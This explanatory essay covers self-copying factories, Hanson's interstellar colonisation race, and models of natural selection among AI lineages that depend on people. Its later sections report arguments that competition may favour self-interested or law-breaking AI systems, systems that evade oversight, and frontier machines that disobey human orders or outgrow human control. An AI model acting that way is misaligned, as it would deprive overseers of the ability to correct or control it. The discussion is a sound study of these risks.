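The scarcest components are precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. The world makes enough suitable reducers for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if all of them went into humanoids. Denain and Rivière think output could grow ten- to thirtyfold by 2030 if demand surged, because reducers, unlike chips, do not need clean rooms. Advanced chips are harder to make locally. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced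 ones, and it uses parts from suppliers in many countries.

There is almost no industry off Earth to copy. The best demonstration so far is MOXIE, an instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover that made oxygen from the Martian atmosphere between 2021 and 2023. It produced 122 grams in total, enough for one person to breathe for about three and a half hours. Blue Origin said in 2023 that it had made solar cells from imitation lunar soil. When SpaceX took over the AI company xAI in February 2026, Elon Musk wrote that factories on the Moon could use local resources to make satellites. This is only a plan so far, and building a factory that can make other factories would be harder still.

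### How fast people can multiply

The Hutterites, a religious community who live on shared farms in Canada and the United States, are the usual example of the fastest sustained human growth. A group of 443 who settled in Dakota in the 1870s had grown to 31,521 by 1990. Their population grew by close to 4 per cent a year for more than a century, doubling about every 18 years.

Hutterites opposed birth control, and according to *Modelling the age pattern of fertility*, married Hutterite women born up to the early 1900s had about ten children each. *The Global Decline in Human Fertility* gives this as an example of the theoretical maximum for humans, compared with an average of four to six children in Neolithic societies. In the 1950s, Time magazine reported 45.9 Hutterite births a year for every 1,000 people. At that rate, the population would have taken 15 years to double even if nobody had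 died.

The Hutterites also meet the condition of inheritance unusually well. They keep their colonies small, averaging around 90 people in 1989, and regularly set up new ones. Fewer than 2 per cent of members left, so the new colonies kept the customs that produced large families. But the Hutterites could buy farmland and rely on modern medicine, which the first settlers on the Moon could not.

People in space also need much more than sunlight and spare parts. An astronaut uses about 0.84 kilograms of oxygen, 3.8 litres of water and just under 2 kilograms of packaged food a day. NASA announced in 2023 that the International Space Station had reached its goal of recovering 98 per cent of the crew's water. The station recovers less than half of the oxygen in the carbon dioxide the crew breathes out, and grows almost none of their food. With the same equipment, each settler would need roughly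 850 kilograms of supplies a year, more than three quarters of it food. A hundred settlers would need about 85 tons a year, nearly the mass of a seed factory.

Lunar soil is about 41 per cent oxygen by mass, so a settlement could extract oxygen from it, but ordinary soil there contains only about 100 parts per million each of carbon and nitrogen. Freitas and Gilbreath calculate that supplying every element in one kilogram of human body would take more than 100,000 kilograms of soil, compared with 45 kilograms for one kilogram of factory. Ice has since been discovered at the lunar poles, which makes this scarcity much less of an obstacle.

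Growing food also takes a lot of energy, which is one reason the engineer Robert Zubrin argued in the 1990s that crewed factories on the Moon were impractical. A person's diet supplies about 120 watts. If crops store 2 per cent of the light they receive as food, and lamps turn half of their electricity into light, feeding one person takes about 12 kilowatts. Binder allows about 1 kilowatt for a robot's body, and the robot's share of a data centre's power adds little. By this estimate, feeding a person on crops grown under lamps takes more than ten times as much power as running a robot.

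Radiation shielding is a smaller problem. Two or three metres of soil on the roof would give good protection. A settler with 40 square metres of living space would need about 180 tons. A factory that digs 4,500 tons of soil to copy itself could cover 25 such homes with the same amount of digging. The lunar design partly buries its main computer to shield it from radiation.

*Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) proposes building up lunar industry beside a small human outpost that grows with it. The outpost would cost about 22 per cent of the civil space budgets of the International Space Station's partner nations, and the whole programme less than 30 per cent, so most of the money would go towards keeping people on the Moon.

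### The same factories for people

People could own self-copying factories too. Freitas and Gilbreath suggest that people might live in the lunar factory and help it reproduce, since "manned machine economies can also self-replicate". If so, the two kinds of settlement would differ in upkeep and birth rates, not in industry.

Suppose 100 people settle beside one lunar factory. Growing their food takes 1.2 megawatts, compared with 1.7 for the factory, so at first their upkeep is a serious burden. After 20 years at the Hutterite growth rate, there are 219 people, and their food takes 2.6 megawatts. If the number of factories has doubled ten times by then, the factories use about 1,700 megawatts. Feeding people takes less than 0.2 per cent of the total power, and the settlement's industry has grown almost as fast as it would have without them.

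The objection is therefore largely right about industry, provided that people's consumption doesn't grow as fast as output. Binder calculates that if people consumed half of all output, the economy would double every 20 months instead of about every 12. After ten years, it would have grown 64-fold, while a machine economy that reinvested everything would have grown about 1,000-fold. This difference would result from people's spending, which they can change, rather than from their biology.

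The need for human workers limits growth more seriously. Binder points out that if people must do one task in 20, production can grow twentyfold as workers move to that task from the other 19. After that, it can grow only as fast as the workforce, which is 4 per cent a year for Hutterites. Binder expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then. Artificial wombs might allow more births, but children would still take as long to grow up.

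If the factories need no workers, a human settlement can grow as fast as a machine settlement in everything except population. After 40 calendar years, the original 100 settlers have become 480 and own about a million factories, or some 2,200 each. No one could supervise that many, so AI systems would have to make nearly all the decisions. A settlement that began as a biological civilisation would then be AI-led in practice, even if people still owned all of it.

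## Hanson's interstellar frontier

A settlement that has filled its own solar system can keep growing only by reaching other stars, where laws and taxes would be hard to enforce. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) argues that selection at this frontier would favour whoever expanded fastest. He wrote the paper to help astronomers search for alien civilisations. Some astronomers had instead expected that only civilisations that gave up material growth would last, so the galaxy would fill with stable and highly ethical ones.

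### Seeds and first arrivals

In Hanson's model, a seed is whatever a colony sends out to found another colony. It lands at a star, builds an industry from local material and launches seeds of its own, most of which break down or hit dust on the way. Hanson assumes that the first seed to reach an unclaimed star keeps it, because he sees no practical way to enforce a claim against ships moving at a large fraction of the speed of light.

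Each colony decides how long to grow before launching seeds, how many to send, and how far and fast they fly. Colonies differ in these choices and pass their preferences on to the colonies they found, which meets Lewontin's three conditions for selection. Selection can therefore operate without any colony wanting to win the race, as long as some happen to be faster and the race goes on for a long time.

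Let x be the distance a seed travels, v its speed, and s the time between its arrival and the launch of the next seeds. One generation then takes

T = s + x/v

and a line of such colonies advances at an average speed of x/T.

Suppose seeds travel 10 light-years per hop at half the speed of light, so that each flight takes 20 years. If each colony launches its own seeds after 100 years, a generation lasts 120 years and the average speed is 10/120, or 0.083 of the speed of light. If each colony launches after 50 years, the average rises to 10/70, or 0.143. The quicker colonies reach a star 1,000 light-years away after 7,000 years. The slower ones arrive after 12,000 years, 5,000 years after the quicker ones settled there.

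Better engines would not help the slower colonies much. If their seeds flew at 99 per cent of the speed of light, the colonies' average speed would rise only from 8.3 to 9.1 per cent of the speed of light, because they spend most of each generation at home.

### One surviving seed

Colonies can't launch immediately, because they first need the resources to build seeds. Let N be the number of seeds a colony can afford and A the number it must launch for one to survive the flight. The fastest sustainable strategy is the one that satisfies Hanson's leading-edge condition:

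maximise x/T, subject to N/A ≥ 1

Suppose half of the seeds fail in every 10 light-years. A hop of 20 light-years then takes 4 seeds for one survivor, and a hop of 80 takes 256. Suppose also that a colony grows quickly for a century and slowly after that. At half the speed of light, its options might be:

| Years before launch | Seeds it can afford | Longest hop with one survivor (light-years) | Years per generation | Average speed (light = 1) |
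|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 20 | 90 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 256 | 80 | 260 | 0.31 |
| 200 | 1,024 | 100 | 400 | 0.25 |

The best time for a colony to launch seeds is when its growth starts to slow. Hanson proves that if seeds fail at a constant rate per light-year, the fastest colonies never launch before then.

Suppose another colony also launches 256 seeds after 100 years, but sends them only 70 light-years. Two survive, so its descendants double every generation, while those of the colony that sends its seeds 80 light-years don't increase. But the descendants of the 70-light-year colony spread at an average speed of 0.29 instead of 0.31, so they gradually fall behind and find the stars ahead already taken. A colony at the front therefore does better with one descendant further out than with two nearer home.

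Sturdier seeds are therefore very valuable. If half the seeds fail every 20 light-years instead of every 10, a colony needs 16 of them for a hop of 80 light-years instead of 256, so it could spend up to 16 times as many resources on each one.

The condition does not include welfare, and neither did the formula for the spread of farming. Hanson compares the front to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonies that fall behind use up whatever supports fast growth and then hurry to catch up, leaving a quiet region with a lot of unused material.

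That may leave room for a second, slower wave, which Hanson acknowledges he has hardly considered. If machines advanced at 0.143 times the speed of light and people at 0.083, then at any time people could have reached about a fifth of the volume that machines had. They could live on whatever the machines had no use for, but only if the machines had moved on instead of staying to defend it.

### Would the seeds be machines?

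The 1998 paper refers only to colonists and seeds, and its equations apply to people as well as machines. In a later chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson imagines seeds ranging in size from a pollen grain to a battleship, and dismisses the gigantic starship with a human crew as a parochial idea from television. But he does not calculate how much slower a human crew would be.

A crew would add upkeep and travel mass to the model. If a colony has to feed people while it grows, it can send out fewer seeds after the same number of years. This disadvantage may be small, since feeding people took very little of the lunar settlement's power once its factories had multiplied. Travel mass is a more serious problem because every seed has to carry it.

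In *Eternity in six hours*, Stuart Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) assume that a self-copying payload for interstellar travel would weigh 30 grams, including an AI and manipulator arms. Their upper bound is 500 tons, from a 1980 design by Robert Freitas. A ship with human couples, life support and a factory would weigh thousands of tons.

The payload also needs fuel to stop. With a fusion rocket, a 30-gram payload travelling at 80 per cent of the speed of light needs a probe of about 13.6 tons. At the same ratio, one 70-kilogram person would need a probe of almost 32,000 tons, not counting air, food or shelter.

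The 30-gram figure is much more speculative than the 500-ton one, because Armstrong and Sandberg base it on natural replicators such as acorns, which can build oak trees but not rockets. A 5,000-ton crewed ship would be more than 100 million times as heavy as the 30-gram payload but only ten times as heavy as the 500-ton one.

People would lose the front to machines even if a crewed seed took only ten times the resources of a machine seed and failed at the same rate. In the earlier example, a colony that could launch 256 machine seeds could launch about 26 crewed ones, which shortens the longest hop from 80 light-years to 47 and lowers the average speed from 0.31 to 0.24.

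Hanson claims only that there is at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants. One of these assumptions is that nobody coordinates the colonies. He also expects the race to start only when growth near Earth slows, because until then richer and more advanced fleets could overtake anyone who left early.

### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In 2012, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that a civilisation with other goals could still keep up with one that only wants to expand. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to colonise the universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. If the Locusts inevitably won almost everything, there would be little point in planning for any other outcome.

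Shulman answers that the Eudaimonians can behave like Locusts until they have claimed the most distant galaxies they can reach, and only then turn to making people happy. Their probes would only need an extra instruction to make this switch. The probes already have to carry huge amounts of data on navigation and manufacturing, so the instruction might add one part in a billion to their storage. The rest of the probe is far heavier than its storage, so Shulman suggests that the instruction might slow it down by only one part in a trillion. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would travel 9,999,999,999.99 light-years in the time the Locusts travelled 10,000,000,000.

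The difference is a hundredth of a light-year, which takes a little under four days to cross at nearly the speed of light. If every flight ran exactly on schedule, even that delay could defeat the Eudaimonians, because the first to arrive gets the whole star. Shulman expects collisions, radiation and random differences in the distances between stars to matter far more. If these shift arrival times by years, the Eudaimonians will win almost half of the races.

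They would still lose in an infinite universe. With a handicap of one part in a trillion, they would be a trillion light-years behind after a journey of a trillion trillion light-years, and the Locusts would have surrounded them by then. But the universe is expanding, and galaxies more than some billions of light-years away are moving out of reach, so the competition for new galaxies would end long before such a small handicap mattered.

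It also helps that computers can copy instructions far more reliably than animals copy genes. Suppose a probe stores three copies of an instruction, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error, and follows the majority. Two or more copies will be wrong only about three times in a trillion, which leaves very little variation for selection to act on.

This is a good answer to accidental mutation but a weaker one to deliberate change. Moravec's companies in space redesign themselves on purpose. A colony clever enough to build a starship factory could also decide that it had misunderstood an instruction, even if it had copied every word correctly.

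Hanson largely agreed with Shulman in a comment. He wrote that a civilisation that controls much of the initial frontier can end up with much of what is left if it first competes as aggressively as everyone else, and uses a star for other purposes only once that star is too far behind the front to matter to the competition. He thought this would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

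Hanson also pointed to his later chapter, which makes the wildfire picture less extreme. A colony can send nearly all its capital onwards and leave a few settlers behind without losing much speed, so selection only weakly discourages leaving them. The settlers then develop the star and can defend it. Suppose two kinds of colony share the front equally, but one leaves settlers at every star it takes and the other at one star in ten. If nobody resettles the abandoned stars, the first kind ends up with about 91 per cent of the settled ones.

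The region behind the front could therefore be full of life, and the kind of life would depend on whom the first colonies left there. People would benefit if the first colonies left people behind, but any who had hoped to follow in a slower second wave would find the best stars already owned.

### Fewer, longer jumps

Selection acts over generations, and the number of generations depends on how far each seed can fly. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years wide, so crossing it in hops of 10 light-years takes 10,000 generations. Armstrong and Sandberg instead propose launching probes directly at distant galaxies. The first colony in each galaxy would then launch probes at nearly all of that galaxy's stars. Probes could get to almost every reachable star in two or three generations this way.

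Suppose one colony in 1,000 has a habit that lets it found 1 per cent more daughter colonies than the others in each generation. After three generations, only 1.03 colonies in 1,000 have the habit, but after 10,000 generations practically every colony does.

The launch would take surprisingly little energy. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about six hours of the Sun's output could send two probes to each of some 760 million galaxies, using the 30-gram payload and fusion rockets. With the 500-ton payload, it would take 11,400 years of that output, which is still short compared with the journey.

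In his later chapter, Hanson assumes that no seed can make a fast and reliable voyage of a million light-years. Armstrong and Sandberg disagree with him about the engineering. Space between galaxies contains much less dust than space between stars, and they estimate that 40 probes per galaxy would be enough for one travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light to arrive. But they assume a probe that folds to a cross-section of one square centimetre and can survive the equivalent of a grenade blast, and nobody has built anything that would test these assumptions. They also concede that dust inside our galaxy might make it necessary to launch from outside it.

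If long jumps work, they protect the civilisation that launches the probes from slow evolution, but not from a rival that launches better ones. The final mix of colonies will resemble the mix at launch, so each side's starting resources matter more. In *Space races*, Anders Sandberg (2018) finds that when two groups can see each other's plans, the one with more resources can beat the other to every target. The richer group sends probes of the same mass to the same places and uses its extra resources to make them faster.

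With perfect engines that turn matter entirely into energy, the speed is

v = c√(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light and f is the fraction of a group's resources that goes into the probes themselves, with the rest used as fuel to launch them. Suppose two groups each build a fleet of the same mass. The richer group has ten times that mass in total, so f is 0.1 and its probes fly at 0.995 of the speed of light. The poorer has twice the mass, so f is 0.5 and its probes fly at 0.866. They arrive 150 years late at every star 1,000 light-years away.

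People would be the poorer group if they had let their share of the solar system's wealth shrink, as they did in the century of saving. The handicap disappears if dust limits everyone to a speed that both groups can reach. The poorer group can also win if the richer one is careless. In one of Sandberg's examples, the richer group flies straight to a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. The poorer group would need 361 years to fly directly, but it arrives after 214 by first gathering material from nearby stars. The richer group could have done the same, and Sandberg calls its failure a major strategic mistake.

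### When copying a rival fails

Shulman's Eudaimonians keep up by copying the Locusts. Writers on AI safety call the general idea the strategy-stealing assumption, a name that comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. It holds that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can gather resources in the same way as their rivals and then use them differently. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined when this might fail in a 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*

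A civilisation may have to destroy galaxies to win the race for them. Suppose that burning up an entire galaxy would get the next ships to their destination 1 per cent faster. The Locusts would burn it, and Eudaimonians who did the same to win would lose the galaxies they wanted. If the Eudaimonians' rival wanted galaxies for some other purpose, even making paperclips, the two could agree to stop the waste. The Locusts have no reason to agree, because they have no other use for the galaxies.

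How much would be lost depends on how much speed can be gained by burning resources. Shulman expects the Eudaimonians to burn some early and then stop, because extra speed is worth less as the universe fills up. Sandberg finds that reaching the highest practical speed takes only a tiny part of the resources within reach. The exception is a race in which everyone has already reached that speed, because rivals might then launch vast numbers of extra probes, each with a small chance of arriving first.

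Carlsmith also describes disadvantages people would have against rivals much more ordinary than Locusts. Biological humans are frail, and a civilisation that wants to protect them has a weakness its rival may not share. Such a civilisation may also refuse to lie or exploit others. It may spend resources to make sure its descendants keep its values, when its rival doesn't care what its own descendants want.

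A rival that doesn't deliberate can also launch earlier. By Sandberg's formula, waiting a year before a journey of a billion light-years is worthwhile if it makes the probes faster by about one part in a billion. A civilisation could therefore debate for a thousand years what to do with the universe and make up the delay by flying one part in a million faster. But it can't make up any delay against a rival that already flies at the highest practical speed, and a rival with fast ships could take every star within several hundred light-years during the debate.

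When questioned, Carlsmith admitted that his use of Locusts was "a little cheat-sy", because he had chosen the rival that suited his argument. Christiano's assumption need not hold for every possible set of values, and real competition might never produce anything like a Locust. Carlsmith still thinks competition tends in that direction, since a civilisation that values growth for its own sake has less reason to spend resources on anything else.

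The Locusts' ability to take stars that other civilisations already hold depends on whether space favours defenders. Hanson assumes that it does, because invaders would have to carry everything across interstellar distances. Sandberg adds that owners could threaten to destroy their own resources, so that an invader would use vast resources and gain nothing. If they are right, the Locusts can keep only what they reach first. If attacking takes few resources, peaceful settlements have to keep matching the Locusts' weapons, and no treaty would end the arms race because Locusts like building weapons.

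Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about space warfare. Nobody has designed the weapons involved, but one commenter on his talk guessed that there is about an 80 per cent chance that defence has the advantage, and that letting Locusts compete freely would therefore lose about 20 per cent of the future's value.

A strong defensive advantage may protect people less than it protects machines. Hanson allows that long-range weapons could make it practical to destroy a settlement even if capturing it would take too many resources. Machines can keep copies of themselves at other stars and rebuild after an attack, but the people in a destroyed settlement would be dead. Sandberg's threat is also less believable when it comes from people who would starve if they carried it out.

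### People who send machines ahead

A biological civilisation that took Shulman's advice would send out machines that expand as fast as any rival's, with orders to hold the stars for people. In his talk, Carlsmith distinguishes the work, the values that direct it and the things those values are about. If parents hire a guard for their children, the guard does the work, the parents decide what it is for and the children benefit. Similarly, the civilisation could leave all the work to machines and still decide what that work was for.

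At the frontier, however, the machines would also have to make the decisions. A colony 1,000 light-years from home would wait 2,000 years for an answer to a question, so it would have to choose its targets, settle disputes and respond to attacks on its own. It would therefore be AI-led in practice, even if humans gave it its orders.

The machines may arrive long before the people they are supposed to serve. At an average speed of 1 per cent of the speed of light, people would take 100,000 years to reach a star 1,000 light-years away, while machines averaging 14.3 per cent would take 7,000. To carry out their orders, the machines would have to hold the star for 93,000 years without using it up, then hand it over to strangers. Error-correcting codes could preserve the wording of the orders for that long, but they could not make the machines obey them.

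The machines could instead raise people from genetic data soon after landing. Storage would not be an obstacle, since Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a gram of diamond could in principle hold about as much data as the world had. Nobody knows how to raise children this way. If it worked, people would be living near the frontier within decades, but they would grow up depending on machines for air, food and education, and would have nowhere else to go.

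As on the farming frontier, machines that travel without people replace them as settlers, but the civilisation that sent the machines may still have won the race as the owner of the stars they reach. If people later live at those stars and can overrule the machines there, their civilisation has arguably survived the competition. If the machines keep the stars and go on expanding, it has in effect founded the AI-led civilisation that displaced it.

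Shulman's version leaves people some control, because the probes could carry an instruction to obey later orders from home. An order sent at the speed of light to a frontier 1,000 light-years away catches up in about 1,170 years if the frontier is moving at 0.143 of that speed, but takes 100,000 years if it is moving at 0.99. People who want to keep control of their probes therefore need a slow frontier, but they then lose the stars to anyone willing to give up that control and expand faster.

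## AI lineages that depend on people

Today's AI systems need people to make their chips, supply their electricity and decide whether to run them, whereas the machines at Hanson's frontier can build an industry at a distant star without help. This dependence gives people some influence over which AI systems multiply, but researchers disagree about whether the ones that multiply will be good for people. Much of the debate is about lineages, which are groups of AI systems that descend from the same model and share its weights (the numbers set in training) or its infrastructure.

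### Wild animals or livestock

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that competition among developers will favour AI systems that act in their own interest. Companies hand more decisions to AI because it is cheaper and faster than people. After months without a mistake, they stop checking its work, and rivals that keep checking fall behind. Some companies also give their systems looser rules than others do, which gives those systems more options.

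Suppose breaking a pollution rule saves a company $1 million and carries a 5 per cent chance of a $10 million fine. An AI system that never breaks the law gives up an average gain of $500,000 each time it follows the rule. If companies copy whichever systems earn the most, systems that break the law will spread. If the fine were $30 million, breaking the rule would lose $500,000 on average, and law-abiding systems would spread instead.

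Hendrycks doubts that a few careful developers could prevent this, because others would build less altruistic systems that outcompete theirs. He also expects AI generations to become very short, perhaps only minutes long, once AI systems develop their own successors. He presents his detailed story as speculative.

Boudry and Friederich (2024) argue in their reply, *The Selfish Machine?*, that meeting Lewontin's conditions for selection does not make a population selfish. Farm animals meet these conditions too, but if a farmer breeds only from the calmest bulls, competition for a place in the herd makes cattle calmer. AI developers likewise choose which systems to copy, and can choose docile ones. They also borrow ideas from rivals and redesign systems from scratch, whereas natural selection mostly works on small variations that parents pass to their offspring.

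Lineages that serve people can multiply very successfully, though their members' lives are not always pleasant. Boudry and Friederich note that people and their livestock now make up more than 96 per cent of the total weight of mammals.

Breeders sometimes get traits they did not want. People bred bulldogs for flat faces, and many bulldogs struggle to breathe as a result. AI companies select for profit, and a profitable system may be bad for its users or for people who never agreed to use it. Domestication is a good reply to the claim that competition must produce selfish AI, but it does not guarantee that AI will be good for people.

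Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. Boudry's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) describes a similar distinction by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. In their "breeder" scenarios, people control reproduction. In their "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls, and AI systems could become dangerous long before they were as intelligent as people. Boudry thinks such an environment is further away than the three suggest.

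### What AI systems need from people in 2026

AI systems are still much closer to livestock than to wild animals. Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT point out in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that people decide which systems to deploy, fund and replicate.

AI lineages probably depend on people most for chips. People run the chip plants and build the ASML lithography machines that the most advanced plants need. If chips lasted five years and deliveries stopped, a lineage whose chips were evenly spread in age would lose a fifth of its original computing power each year and have none left after five. AI systems also rely on people to build and repair power stations and grids, and a grid operator can disconnect a data centre.

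The money AI systems earn belongs to the companies that run them, which decide whether to spend it on more copies. Those companies need investors and customers. A developer can retire a working model because a newer one sells better.

The dependence is weakest in software. An AI system that can write and correct code might recover from some faults without human help, but it could not replace a burnt-out electrical transformer.

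When AI lineages depend on people, only some of those people choose which lineages run. A technician who replaces a chip, for example, has no say in which lineage will run on it. Investors, large customers and the managers of AI and cloud companies make most of these choices, and they may keep a profitable system running even if it harms other people.

### Helping people as insurance

Lo and Zhao use a model to test whether depending on people leads AI systems to help them. The model counts AI systems in instances, each a fixed amount of computing power. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting between three months and a year. In each generation, a share f of a lineage's instances do something useful for people, such as public-health work. The others put all their resources into making more copies, and each produces m new instances. Helping uses a fraction c of an instance's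 resources, so a helpful instance produces only m(1 − c).

In each generation, a failure strikes the whole lineage with probability p. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents at once on one mathematical problem, and a fault in their shared model might have stopped them all. After a failure, each instance leaves A successors through the lineage's own repairs, and H more if people choose to restore it. People restore a helpful instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s.

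Without rewards in normal times, the lineage's long-run growth rate per generation is

p log[A + (1 − s)H + f(2s − 1)H] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − cf)]

The first term covers failures and rises with f if people choose more accurately than a coin toss. The second term covers normal generations and falls with f because helping uses resources. The logarithms reflect compounding, as in the Kelly rule for investors.

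The table applies the formula to 100 generations with two failures. It uses values from one of Lo and Zhao's examples, where p is 0.02 and c is 0.10, and assumes that people always choose correctly, that H is 1 and that the lineage can't repair itself.

| Share of instances that help people | Growth factor in a normal generation (no help = 1) | Share left after a failure | Final size (largest = 100) |
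|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 10% | 68 |
| 20% | 0.98 | 20% | 100 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 50% | 30 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 100% | 0.6 |

The best share of instances to have helping people is p/c, or 20 per cent. Helping people puts the lineage at a disadvantage in normal generations but protects it against a failure, and the disadvantage would be too great if every instance helped. No instance has to care about people or foresee a failure for this to work.

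Helping people gives an AI lineage an advantage only if people favour the lineages that help them when choosing which to restore. If a lineage makes people healthier and they then restore every lineage equally, its rivals benefit just as much without using any resources to help. If people choose at random, selection favours lineages that give no help.

The insurance also depends on instances acting independently, which is a serious weakness because copies of one model may well behave alike. If every copy did the same thing in each generation, the lineage couldn't insure only a fifth of itself, and selection would favour either always helping or never helping. In this example, it would favour always helping only if the lineage's own repair capacity were below about 0.6 per cent of people's.

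### Two thresholds

If people only restore systems and give no other rewards, selection favours some help when people choose accurately enough:

s > [(1 − p)c(1 + A/H) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

In the example, people must choose correctly more than 86 per cent of the time if the lineage can't repair itself, and about 93 per cent if its own capacity is a tenth of theirs.

The same condition sets a limit on the lineage's autonomy:

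A/H < (2s − 1)p / [(1 − p)c] − (1 − s)

Even if people choose perfectly, selection favours not helping them once the lineage's repair capacity reaches about 20 per cent of people's own. If people choose with 95 per cent accuracy, that threshold falls to 13 per cent. A lineage can therefore stop benefiting from helping people long before it can manage without them.

Both thresholds are much easier to meet when helping takes few resources. If it takes 1 per cent of an instance's resources instead of 10, people need to be right only 60 per cent of the time. If they choose perfectly, selection then favours some help until the lineage can repair itself twice as well as people can.

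People can also reward help in normal times. If B is the reward as a fraction of an instance's normal output, selection favours helping all the time when (2s − 1)B is at least c. With 90 per cent accuracy (s = 0.9), and if helping uses 10 per cent of normal output (c = 0.1), a reward of 12.5 per cent is enough, however well the lineage can repair itself. Regular rewards are therefore a more dependable incentive than a promise of rescue, as long as people have the resources to provide them.

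### Growing out of dependence

Suppose a lineage can also invest in its own repairs. In the example, with H at 1 and perfect choice by people, giving up one unit of resources to help people brings back 10 units after a failure. Selection favours helping if the same unit spent on backup systems brings back 9, but if better technology raises that return to 11, selection favours backup systems and help drops to zero at once.

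AI systems can also outgrow people's capacity to repair them. Suppose people can restore a million instances after each failure, and each instance leaves an average of 0.05 instances through its own repairs. In a population of a million, selection favours a helpful share of 15 per cent. In a population of 3 million, people can restore only a third as many per instance, and the share falls to 5 per cent. It reaches zero at about 4.1 million, although neither the technology nor people's accuracy has changed.

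The loss becomes permanent if the AI population can keep growing without people. In this example, that requires each instance to supply the resources for more than about 1.06 new ones in a normal generation. Otherwise, failures keep reducing the population and may make help worthwhile again.

This kind of dilution applies to technicians and spare chips because their supply is limited. But a software patch can repair any number of copies, so how soon AI numbers weaken people's influence depends on whether hardware or software failures are more common.

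### Who checks the machines?

Someone has to find out which systems are helpful, and checking takes time and money. If everyone benefits from good AI whether they check or not, each person would rather leave the checking to others. In the example, if people who check are always right and everyone else chooses at random, at least 71 per cent of people must check before selection favours helping at all.

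In Lo and Zhao's version, checking is a trait that people inherit. If checking brings no private benefit, people who check have fewer descendants and eventually die out. If it brings enough, the result depends on how many people check at the start. If enough do, AI becomes more helpful, which makes checking more worthwhile and spreads it further. Otherwise, checking disappears.

Human generations take 25 to 30 years, so this process would be very slow. People also copy each other's habits and pay taxes for inspectors. But checking could disappear much faster through the market. A hospital that buys a cheap, unchecked system has more money for beds in its next budget than one that pays for an inspection.

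### When some help is not enough

To find out whether people survive, Lo and Zhao need an equation for human growth, and they assume this one:

growth rate per human generation = γ + E[fb − (1 − f)d]

Here γ is the growth rate without AI, b is the benefit of helpful activity and d the harm of self-directed activity. E measures people's exposure to AI and rises with the number of AI instances per person. If E has an upper limit Eₘₐₓ, people need a helpful share of at least

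(d − γ/Eₘₐₓ)/(b + d)

Suppose people choose perfectly and a lineage's own repair capacity is 1 per cent of people's. Selection in the earlier example then favours a helpful share of 19 per cent. Let b = 0.4, d = 0.2 and Eₘₐₓ = 1. If the human population would grow by about 10 per cent a generation without AI (γ = 0.1), it needs a helpful share of 17 per cent, so it survives and grows by 1.4 per cent a generation. If γ is close to zero, it needs 33 per cent, so it eventually shrinks by about 8 per cent a generation. It dies out if AI can also outgrow it without human repairs.

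Lo and Zhao assume that γ is positive, which would stop being true in the 2080s if the United Nations projection is right.

The results about human survival and the proof that people who check may die out both depend on this assumed equation. The thresholds for accuracy and autonomy do not depend on it, nor do the effects of investment and dilution on the helpful share. The equation has no terms for food, land or wages. Harm to people from self-directed AI is built in as an assumption, whereas in Korinek's model the proposed cause of that harm is the price of land.

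In the same model, people avoid extinction if AI can't repair itself at all. As the number of people falls, they repair fewer machines, so the AI population collapses after failures and people can recover. In one simulation, both populations rise and fall repeatedly, even though the helpful share stays at 20 per cent, below the 32 per cent that people need.

When AI can repair itself, luck can decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao show two simulations that differ only in when failures happen. In one, five failures in the first human generation hold AI back long enough for people to multiply and gain more influence, and both populations thrive. In the other, only one failure happens early, so AI expands too quickly and people die out. People reached safety within ten human generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 simulations.

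These percentages are weak evidence about the real world, because nobody has good estimates of the inputs. Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative, with no self-repair. The helpful share was high enough for human survival in 2.4 per cent of the combinations, or 36.4 per cent when people added a reward worth 20 per cent of normal output. Choosing more favourable ranges for four of the inputs raised the share without the reward from 2.4 to 99.7 per cent.

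Selection may also be too slow to matter much. In three of the simulations with two AI generations a year, a lineage population typically took 600 to 2,200 generations, or 300 to 1,100 years, to approach the best share. Developers would presumably redesign their systems many times before then.

For now, people can refuse to deploy AI systems that don't help them, although severe penalties combined with unreliable checks may favour systems that evade oversight. Once this control ends, help can disappear quickly. If helping uses 5 per cent of a lineage's resources and people repair all systems equally, whether or not they help, then after 50 generations a fully helpful lineage falls to about 8 per cent of its original size relative to a fully self-directed one.

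### Seven agents and one scarce resource

AI systems from different lineages may also hinder each other by competing for a shared resource. In a hospital, for instance, monitors, pumps and ventilators from several manufacturers might share one wireless channel, and an overload could delay an urgent alert. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), the physicist Neil Johnson tested this kind of competition with seven agents running small language models of 124 to 410 million parameters.

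In each round, every agent either tried to use a shared resource or held back. The resource had room for one to six agents, depending on the simulation. The language models received only the number of agents that had tried in recent rounds and predicted the next number. A separate program turned each prediction into a probability of trying, which also depended on whether the agent tended to follow its model's prediction or do the opposite. An agent gained a point if it tried when there was room or held back when the resource was overloaded. Otherwise it lost a point. Johnson ran 20 simulations of 500 rounds for each capacity and compared the results with those of simpler populations.

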